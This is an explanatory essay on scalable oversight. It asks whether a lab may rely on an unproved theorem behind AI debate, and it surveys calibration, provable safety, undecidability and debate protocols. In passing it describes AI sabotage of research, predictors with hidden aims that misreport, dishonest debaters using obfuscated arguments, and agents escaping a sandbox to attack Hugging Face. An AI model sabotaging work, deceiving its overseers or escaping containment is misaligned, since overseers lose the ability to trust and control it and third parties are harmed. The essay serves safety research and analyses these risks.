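# Relying on an AI oversight scheme without a proof that it works

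## The decision and the ideas it needs

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. In an oversight scheme, people or weaker AI systems check a stronger system's work according to fixed rules. One much-studied scheme is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, and a human judge decides who won. Whether such a scheme works depends partly on mathematics, such as whether the rules let an honest debater beat a dishonest one. Researchers have proved some claims of this sort, under assumptions. They believe others without proof, sometimes very strongly, and anyone who wants to use the scheme has to decide whether that belief is good enough.

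### A laboratory with an unproved claim

Suppose a laboratory has a model that is better at AI research than its staff. The staff send it a question in the evening, and it works overnight in a datacentre with no outside connection and returns a paper in the morning. Before anyone acts on the paper, a second copy of the model argues against it in a debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe nearly this arrangement in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They fear sabotage, such as faked data or a bug slipped into the code, which the staff would then build on. In their version, each run lasts about twelve hours and replaces one or two weeks of human labour. The laboratory holds several debates on each paper and uses the paper only if it survives all of them.

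The setting is close to current practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can already carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expects an automated researcher to work on safety too, and warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. The debate is still missing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, but finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scheme of this kind in production.

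*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons not to rely only on staff reading the papers. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The model's mistakes may also look nothing like a human colleague's, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

So the laboratory turns to debate, and its mathematicians write down the claim it needs, precisely enough to be either true or false. The claim is that the honest side can win on the kind of question the laboratory asks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proved that honesty wins where a question breaks down stably into smaller ones, meaning roughly that a few wrong answers to the smaller questions do not change the answer to the original one. Nobody has shown that the laboratory's questions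 break down like that, or that honesty wins if they don't. The people best placed to judge, and a good AI predictor, think the claim is 99% likely to be true. The laboratory must decide whether to rely on it.

The 99% is an assumption for the example. It does not come from the experiments on debate, which measure how actual judges perform and have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the raw accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from about 85% to 90%. The raw accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from about 85% to 79%, though a drop of that size could be chance. The mathematical claim is also only one part of the safety argument made by Buhl and colleagues, which requires that training has actually produced a model that plays the debate game well, that the model's behaviour does not drift once in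 use, and that the laboratory can tolerate some errors. So even if the mathematics has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument holds will be lower.

### The terms

The 99% is a credence, the probability that someone assigns to a statement. A mathematician who would bet at most $99 to win $1 if a conjecture is true has a credence of 99% in it. The conjecture is already true or false, so the number describes the mathematician's information rather than a random event.

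Credences are useful to others only if they are calibrated, which means that statements given 90% turn out true about 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A forecaster who gives 99% to each of 200 conjectures is calibrated at that level if about two of them are false. So nobody can tell from a single claim whether its 99% was well judged without a record of many other claims. Much safety work still depends on calibration. Bowkis and colleagues define the end product of automated safety research as a calibrated probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden aim. AI predictors are not automatically calibrated. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models break elementary rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%.

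A proof is a finite chain of deductions from agreed starting points, and it can settle infinitely many cases at once. For example, 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) shows that any two even numbers have an even sum, which no list of worked sums could show. A proof's conclusion is only as certain as its starting points. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the use of proofs to show that a system meets a precise description, as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

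People make mistakes in long proofs and miss mistakes in other people's. A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, so that a small program can verify each step. The largest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof in November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by hand. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several proof-checkers on it. Machine checking matters for oversight because the reader doesn't have to trust the author. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians can use AI-written Lean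 proofs of smaller results without worrying that the model made them up.

The Riemann hypothesis also supplies the standard example of a conditional theorem, a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, this follows". For generations mathematicians proved results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* mentions reams of such results. The deductions were sound, but nobody could assert the conclusions outright until November. The debate theorem of Li and colleagues is also conditional, with stable breakdown as its assumption.

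Theorists want a proof about debate to show completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest party can get true claims accepted, so if the overnight paper is right, the model can defend it successfully whatever the critic tries. Soundness means that the scheme rejects false claims with high probability, so if the paper's main result is false, an honest critic can nearly always get it rejected, whatever the author argues. Both are needed, since a judge could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every paper, which would be useless, or perfect completeness by accepting every paper, which would be dangerous. The laboratory's safety depends on soundness, because a failure of completeness wastes good research, which is a serious loss but one the laboratory can survive.

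### Random failures and false theorems

Soundness holds only "with high probability", so even a proved scheme has a failure rate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the critic attacks a randomly chosen part of the argument, which may happen to be true. Repeating the debate makes this kind of failure less likely. If one run exposes a false paper with probability 1/4, twenty independent runs all miss it with probability (3/4)<sup>20</sup>, about 0.3%. Repetition does not reduce the 1% doubt about the theorem, because if the theorem is false, all twenty runs may be worthless.

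Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the engineers' names for the two sorts of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as how the next coin toss will land. Epistemic uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of the world, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair, and more information can reduce it. Doubt about a theorem is purely epistemic, and a proof would remove nearly all of it.

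A component that fails independently in 1% of debates differs in practice from a claim that has a 1% chance of being false, and the difference shows up over many uses. This comparison assumes the worst case for the claim, in which every debate fails if the claim is false.

| Over 1,000 debates | Component fails at random 1% of the time | 1% credence that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
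| Chance of no failure at all | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of 50 or more failures | less than 1 in a billion billion | 1% |

The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so which is worse depends on how the harm adds up. If a single failure is a disaster, the random component is much worse, because it is almost certain to fail at least once over 1,000 debates. If the laboratory can tolerate scattered failures but not a long run of them, the false claim is worse. The second condition applies to the arrangement in Buhl and colleagues, who assume that effective sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions and that a low error rate keeps the model below that number. Such a design can tolerate random errors, but a false theorem removes the reason for believing that the error rate is low.

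Software engineers have a formula for this. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write *p* for the probability that a program has no serious faults at all, and *q* for the chance that it fails on a given use if it does have one. The probability of surviving *n* independent uses is then

$$p + (1-p)(1-q)^n.$$

As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero but the first stays the same. With *p* = 0.99, the chance of never seeing a failure is at least 99%, however large *n* is. The three authors think this explains how aircraft certification works even though no test programme could cover a whole fleet's lifetime flights. Assurance work before certification supports a high *p*. Flight tests and then six months of service with a small fleet give some protection in case the software does have faults, and each period without a failure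 justifies the next, larger one.

The floor holds over repeated use of one claim, but not over many claims. *AI for software engineering* (2025) cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that if each of a program's thousand modules is correct with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability 37%. If a safety argument depended on thirty independent mathematical claims, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all thirty were right would be about 74%.

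The aircraft reasoning also assumes that nobody is looking for the fault. Weather and passengers do not search a flight computer for the one input that crashes it, so *q* stays small and a clean record is evidence of reliability. If a false claim would show in 1% of debates, a thousand clean debates would cut the laboratory's doubt from 1% to less than one in a million. But if the flaw appears only when a debater exploits it, and the debater does so only when the stakes are high, a thousand clean low-stakes debates leave the doubt at 1%. Training can make things worse because it rewards whatever wins, and if the claim is false, some dishonest way of arguing may win.

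A search for flaws can quickly undo a clean record, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Kang and Kim (2026) recount in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment in which it was evaluating an unreleased model. Agents built on the model escaped by chaining together several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fault was in software rather than in a theorem, but the defender is in the same position in both cases, because a record of failed attacks looks the same whether there is no flaw or there is one that nobody has found yet.

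Installing the scheme twice does not help either. Littlewood and Rushby point out that two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands do not make a system that fails once in a million, even if their programs are written separately, because the inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Two debates that rest on the same false theorem are a more extreme case. A safeguard of a different kind can help. Littlewood and Rushby took their problem from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a complex software system and a much simpler hard-wired one can each shut down the reactor. They proved that the chance of both failing on a randomly chosen demand is at most the failure rate of the complex system multiplied by the probability that the simple one has any design fault. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the probability of a fault is 1%, the bound is 1 in 100,000. The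 laboratory could hope for something similar by adding an independent monitor to its debates, but the result applies to demands that arrive at random, not to ones chosen by a capable opponent.

### Two answers

One answer to the laboratory is that no one should rely on a claim on which safety depends until it has been proved. Kang and Kim take this view of software. They argue that safety is a statement about every possible input, so no finite list of passed tests can establish it, and that engineers should build a system that contains an AI agent so that the system is proved safe before deployment.

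The other answer is that a calibrated probability is enough if the remaining risk is small enough given the stakes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design a safeguard along these lines. A predictor trained to be calibrated estimates how likely an output is to cause harm, and the system withholds the output if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. On this view, the laboratory should treat the 1% like any other risk and weigh it against the downsides of waiting.

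## Why some demand proof and others accept probability

The best-known case for demanding proof is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They propose that powerful computers should run a program only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets an agreed specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do. People would write the specification, with AI help. AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof-checker. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing else can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at any task.

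### The arguments for proof

The main argument for demanding proof is that an oversight scheme may fail in rare cases. Passing tests cannot rule these out, as Kang and Kim also argue, and a highly capable AI will search for them on purpose. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

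Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, measured how much a deliberate opponent matters. He generated 2.2 million short random programs, about 1.6% of which eventually performed a forbidden operation. Running each program for 128 steps caught all of those. He then wrote programs to defeat each of eight checking methods. Each program obtained the checker's verdict on itself and did the opposite. Only the checker that ran these programs for their full allotted time judged them correctly.

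Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find the way. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a statement that holds in every structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms, and on the fact that computers have finitely many states.

If no proof exists that a fully described finite machine has a property, then some reachable state violates that property. Otherwise, a list of all the reachable states would prove that none does. But the list may be too long to write out, since 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The argument also applies only to properties for which no proof exists, whereas the laboratory has a claim for which nobody has *found* a proof. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167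 years, even though there was no counterexample for an attacker to find.

One of Pérez-Acle's programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open in November 2026, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. In his test the program got past two million without finding one. Someone who insists on proof has to refuse to run the program, while someone who accepts a high probability that the conjecture is true can run it. No opponent, however intelligent, can make the conjecture false. A capable attacker is more likely to expose an existing flaw, but does not make a flaw more likely to exist. The laboratory's 1% doubt therefore stays at 1%, but the laboratory should expect the worst if the doubt is justified.

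The argument from trust seems to me stronger than the argument from rare exceptions.

People can use a machine-checked proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker that is only 300 lines long. The laboratory's 99% credence lacks this protection because it comes partly from an AI predictor. A predictor with a hidden aim could report 99% for a claim it had good reason to doubt. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an adversary can easily manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence.

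Length also weakens a proof less than it weakens an informal argument. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay from 2014 or earlier, quotes a 2005 remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. The steps of an informal argument can fail independently, so small doubts add up, as they do in Dijkstra's thousand-module program.

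Another argument for proof is that a permanent loss of control over AI would allow no second try, whereas engineers have often learned from disasters. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the cost of proof with a world economy of $105 trillion a year and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. These stakes are a good reason to spend heavily on safety, but they favour proof only if it removes more risk than the same money would remove in other ways.

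MIRI acknowledges that a proof doesn't remove all risk, because the specification may leave out something that matters and the proof may contain a mistake, as published security proofs in cryptography sometimes have. In the essay, MIRI sums up its position on advanced AI with the slogan "If we prove it correct, it might work", and adds that an unproved design definitely won't. It gives good reasons why a proved design could still fail, but none for its claim that an unproved one definitely will.

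### Guarantees short of proof

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and fourteen others. The paper proposes a less demanding standard, a quantitative guarantee with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows how far the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a full proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as the verifier uses more computing power. The laboratory's 99% would not qualify as it stands, because nothing limits how wrong it could be.

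In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called for a ban on AGI without provable safety bounds, but accepted "quantitative safety bounds at least" as an alternative. He compared this to the rule that drug companies must know how often their products cause side effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 4 for one does not correspond to level 4 for another.

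| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of a pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made models | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
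| 4 | Models with a proof that they respect the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some terms to the world | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
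| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to follow |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The laboratory's scheme would be near the bottom of the middle column even if someone proved the claim about debate, because human judges decide which papers are acceptable.

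The 2024 paper also has a simple calculation of how doubt about the world model weakens a proof. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, and that someone has proved the AI safe relative to the model. The AI is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If *ε* is one in 10,000 and the AI takes 1,000 steps, this comes to about 90%. So even a flawless proof can give the user only a probability, which may be lower than the laboratory's 99%. Bengio, another of the seventeen, moved further towards probability in 2026 with the calibrated predictor described earlier.

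### Objections and replies

Most of the detailed objections date from 2024, and supporters had answered them by early 2025. The central objection is that proof only moves the doubt elsewhere. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, an October talk, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) complained that with a world model "you've just moved it around a bit", since someone must now show that the model matches reality. He develops a software-testing tool with about a million users and likes formal verification, but he thinks its advocates claim too much. He cited Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA-synthesis machines should run only with a proof of safety. He said that proving a sequence harmless to people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

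Supporters reply that a world model can be inexact as long as it is sound, meaning that it never rules out anything that could really happen. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be safe. A simpler option is to let the machine make only sequences on an approved list, and to prove that nobody can bypass the list. Critics doubt that sound models of complicated things can be precise enough to be useful, and they ask what a sound model of human psychology would look like. The supporters' reply is convincing where experts can draw a generous boundary around what might happen, as they can with an approved list, but much less so for systems that talk to people.

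Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact may be irrelevant to the real system. Supporters largely agree, and want to verify the outputs that pass through a gate, not the inside of the model.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to write "cause no harm" as a formula. Supporters of proof reply that a specification can be much narrower than human values. An engineer might prove only that, for the next two steps, the system stays where a simple backup controller can still bring it to safety. A proof's assumptions are also explicit, so outsiders can challenge them, while other approaches to AI safety often leave theirs unstated. But supporters concede that the method suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because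 natural language is too open-ended to specify. The laboratory's debates are in natural language and a person judges them, so a proof could cover the rules of the debate but not the judge.

An AI could also hide a message or a trap inside an output that meets its specification. Supporters suggest demanding a proof that the output is the *only* correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. That could work for a problem with a single answer, but it would not help with a research paper, because there are countless correct ways to write one.

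Critics add that a proof about a design does not show that the actual machine matches the design. Supporters would use cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to ensure the match, although people would then have to trust the hardware.

By 2019, alignment researchers disagreed about whether other engineering relies on proof or on tests. One side pointed to wind tunnels and crash tests, and argued that a test covers one situation while a proof has to cover them all. The other side answered that engineers start from a theory of why the design should work and use tests to catch mistakes. Engineers also build in safety margins, such as making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number to double in an AI system. A proof also doesn't have to go through every case separately. Someone who understands why a sorting program works already has most of what they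 need to prove that it always sorts correctly. On this view, a proof matters mainly as evidence of understanding, and the lack of one is a warning that the designers may not understand their system.

It would therefore help to know where the laboratory's 99% comes from. If the experts can explain why honest debaters ought to win and lack only some technical steps, they have much of what a proof would show. If they are confident only because nobody has found a counterexample, they are relying on a kind of test, and even a perfect test result can leave them with a fairly weak conclusion. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without human intervention. One may infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the same test, and the result may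 stop applying if other drivers change how they behave around such cars.

The last objection is that proofs would take too long. Some threats from AI have already arrived, and the critics feared that AI would become good enough to help with world models and specifications only when it was too late. Hatfield-Dodds added that verified conventional software would lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so developers would keep using systems without proofs. Supporters expected AI to speed up the work, and they were right about theorem-proving, as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But the critics had mostly granted that point. Their doubts were about modelling the world and specifying what counts as safe, and progress in mathematics does not settle those. There is also a case for waiting, because developers have to repeat their tests on each new model, while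 Dalrymple and colleagues expect specifications and verification methods to serve for many. A theorem about debate could likewise serve the laboratory for years. Both Hatfield-Dodds and the researchers he criticises favour working on several approaches at once.

### Is proof possible at all?

A more radical objection is that nobody could prove an AI safe even with unlimited time. It usually starts from Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why by describing a program that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned", so the verifier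 is wrong either way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies the result to guardrails, the filters between an AI and the computer it uses, and concludes that none can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

These results apply to verifiers that must handle *every* program. Melo and colleagues accept the results but reply that engineers can build AI systems from parts with proven properties, so they never have to verify an arbitrary program. In one of their designs, a judging function checks each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The design works for any model that is certain to finish its calculation, provided someone can write the judging function. Melo and colleagues see this as support for Tegmark and Omohundro.

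*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that considering only finite machines does not make universal verification possible, because no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. The mathematics is right, but it does not address the reply that an engineer needs a proof only about the one machine that will be built, and can choose a machine that makes the proof easier.

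Pérez-Acle, who proved some of the strongest impossibility results, also worked out what remains possible. A gatekeeper can avoid classifying all programs if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. It can then reject everything else. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny machines, a simple rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Such a gatekeeper keeps soundness and gives up some completeness, which is the trade-off the laboratory would want.

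A result from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had more publicity. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails. A journal published the paper in May 2026, and in June NIST announced in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (an input designed to make an AI break its rules).

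The proof shows less than NIST claims. Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt *x* is more than *n* bits long". For any *n*, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. But suppose a checker could prove it of some prompt when *n* is large. A short program could then search through all possible proofs for such a proof and print the prompt it concerns, contradicting the statement that was proved. So there are truths about forbidden prompts that no checker can prove. But these truths are about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that. For example, a filter that accepts only a short list of approved prompts is finite and lets no forbidden prompt through. It would be too restrictive for a useful chatbot, but it is a counterexample to NIST's claim as stated.

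Experiments give better evidence that guardrails fail, and Vassilev cites recent ones in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. His practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly, to make a successful attack cost more than attackers can afford. This advice accepts some risk, as does the second answer to the laboratory.

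None of these theorems shows that the laboratory's claim is unprovable. The claim concerns one set of debate rules, and Li and colleagues have proved that honesty wins under an added assumption. Some true statements have no proof from the usual axioms, and the claim could be one of them, but none of the work described here gives a reason to think so.

### How the positions have changed

The largest attempt to put the 2024 proposal into practice has changed course. David Dalrymple, its first author, set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a 28 November interview, Dalrymple stood by the vision but said that the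 speed of AI progress had changed how to pursue it. The programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead build better mathematical tools for general ones.

Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, now directs the programme. In its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann still wants mathematical guarantees, and warns that without them society will suffer security failures and miss out on useful AI that nobody dares to adopt. But she also writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds raised much the same problem as an objection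 in 2024.

Others, such as Kang and Kim (2026), still demand proof. That demand is easier to meet for the laboratory's claim than for most cases in this dispute, because the claim is mathematical and proving it doesn't require modelling a virus or a city. The critics' main objection applies at the next step, where the laboratory has to show that its actual debaters, judges and questions match those the theorem describes.

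## Stating the claim: what has been proved about AI debate

The sentence "debate works" combines several claims. A proof could settle the claims about the rules of a game, but the laboratory needs other kinds of evidence for those about people, training methods and the questions that researchers actually ask.

Theorists treat the human judge as a black box, called an oracle, that answers short questions with yes or no. They count an answer to a long question as correct if it follows from the oracle's answers to short ones. The mathematics does not cover whether people's answers to the short questions are true.

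Buhl and colleagues make the split by imagining a slow procedure that would write out every argument and counterargument on a question, break them down until a person could judge each piece, and have people judge all the pieces. It would take too much work for anyone to run. A debate follows one path through the same tree, just as a single game of Go follows one path through all the possible games. A proof can show that two good debaters reach the answer the slow procedure would have given, but not that this answer is true or that training produces good debaters.

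| Part of the claim | Could a proof settle it? | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the honest winning strategy | Yes | |
| With best play, debate gives the slow procedure's answers | Yes | |
| Small errors in the pieces do not change the answer | Only for a formally described class of questions | Samples of real questions |
| The slow procedure's answers are true | No | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
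| Training produces debaters close to best play | Only for simple models of training | Tests of the trained debaters |
| Debaters do not hold back good moves during training | Unclear | Inspection of the model's internals |
| The model stays honest in use, and a few errors do no great harm | No | Continued training, analysis of possible sabotage |

Most of the theorems since 2018 concern the top three rows.

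### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved the first theorem about debate in *AI safety via debate*. Counting primes shows how it works. Suppose an author claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are actually 78,498. The author must say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. The critic picks a wrong half, the author splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge can catch the error by checking the addition in each round and testing whether that last number is prime, without counting the primes below one million.

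The general theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Moderate" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) The proof uses a known fact about this class. A question *q* in PSPACE has the answer yes exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1,$$

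where *H* is a test that the judge can carry out quickly. Read as a game, the formula means that the author has an opening statement such that, whatever the critic replies, the author has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for the author. So if both sides play perfectly, the author wins exactly when the answer is yes.

The result assumes perfect play, which is a problem in practice. To pick the half with the wrong count, the critic must know the true counts, and no known method could compute them for a range of 600-digit numbers. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, describing their complexity results as "analogies only" and treating their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as something to test by experiment.

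### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on games in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being the bad one.

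Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration comes from cryptography and uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater who denies this can name some number *X* and claim that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always identify a false one could find the factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. They don't think this example would fool a judge, because the argument looks odd, unlike the ones about physics.

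Checking steps at random helps little. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge needs about 4,600 random checks for a 99% chance of finding it, which is more work than reading the whole argument. The judge also cannot distrust all long arguments, because an honest debater may need one too, and a dishonest opponent can always say that it must contain a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters can verify in full.

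The 2018 theorem is still true, but it assumes debaters of unlimited ability, which no laboratory can train. A machine-checked proof would not have solved this problem. Irving and others had pointed it out years earlier, and the experiments showed that ordinary people, arguing in ordinary language, ran into it all the time. A theorem's assumptions therefore need at least as much scrutiny from the laboratory as its proof, and trying the scheme on real questions may be the quickest way to find out which assumption fails.

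### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need for debaters with unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, one debater (the author) writes out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other (the critic) names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The honest side needs little more computing power than the task itself takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The trick with the factors no longer works, because a dishonest author would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

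A second theorem allows for judges who disagree. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, whose author must leave out any study with a clear flaw. Suppose the author leaves one out and estimates that 3/4 of human raters would call it flawed. If the critic objects, raters vote on that study, and the author wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4. This works only if the final answer is not too sensitive to the raters' judgments. For some fixed number *K*, changing every probability by at most *δ* must change the chance that the final answer is yes by less than *Kδ*.

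The number of votes after an objection is proportional to *K*<sup>2</sup> and does not grow with the length of the task. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million votes. A practical version could probably manage with far fewer, since the proof was only meant to show that the number stays fixed, but a protocol that is "efficient" in a theorem may not be practical to run. The three authors also wrote a machine-checked proof of this result, with somewhat different constants, and advise readers who are unsure to trust the machine-checked ones.

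The protocol requires the author to be able to write down the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that when a model reaches an answer by a short calculation in its own terms, a version in steps that people can judge may be far too long to produce. Human experts have a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. For the overnight research paper, the author would have to document every line of code and every experimental choice fully enough to answer any possible criticism in advance.

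### Estimating where the flaw is

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol that keeps the short path through the tree and tries to make obfuscated arguments unprofitable. The author again splits a claim into sub-claims, but the critic now gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. The author then picks a sub-claim, says whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. At each level, the author gains points if the critic's probabilities for the new sub-claims imply that its earlier probability for the claim they support was wrong in the direction the author predicted, and loses points if they imply it was wrong in the other direction. At the bottom, a person judges the last sub-claim, and that verdict replaces the critic's new probabilities in the scoring.

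Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the author picks one and argues that 90% is too low, the sub-claim will usually be true, and the author gains a little because the critic was off by only ten percentage points. Occasionally it will be false, and the author loses heavily. On average the author gains nothing, so an honest critic can beat an obfuscated argument by expressing the right amount of uncertainty.

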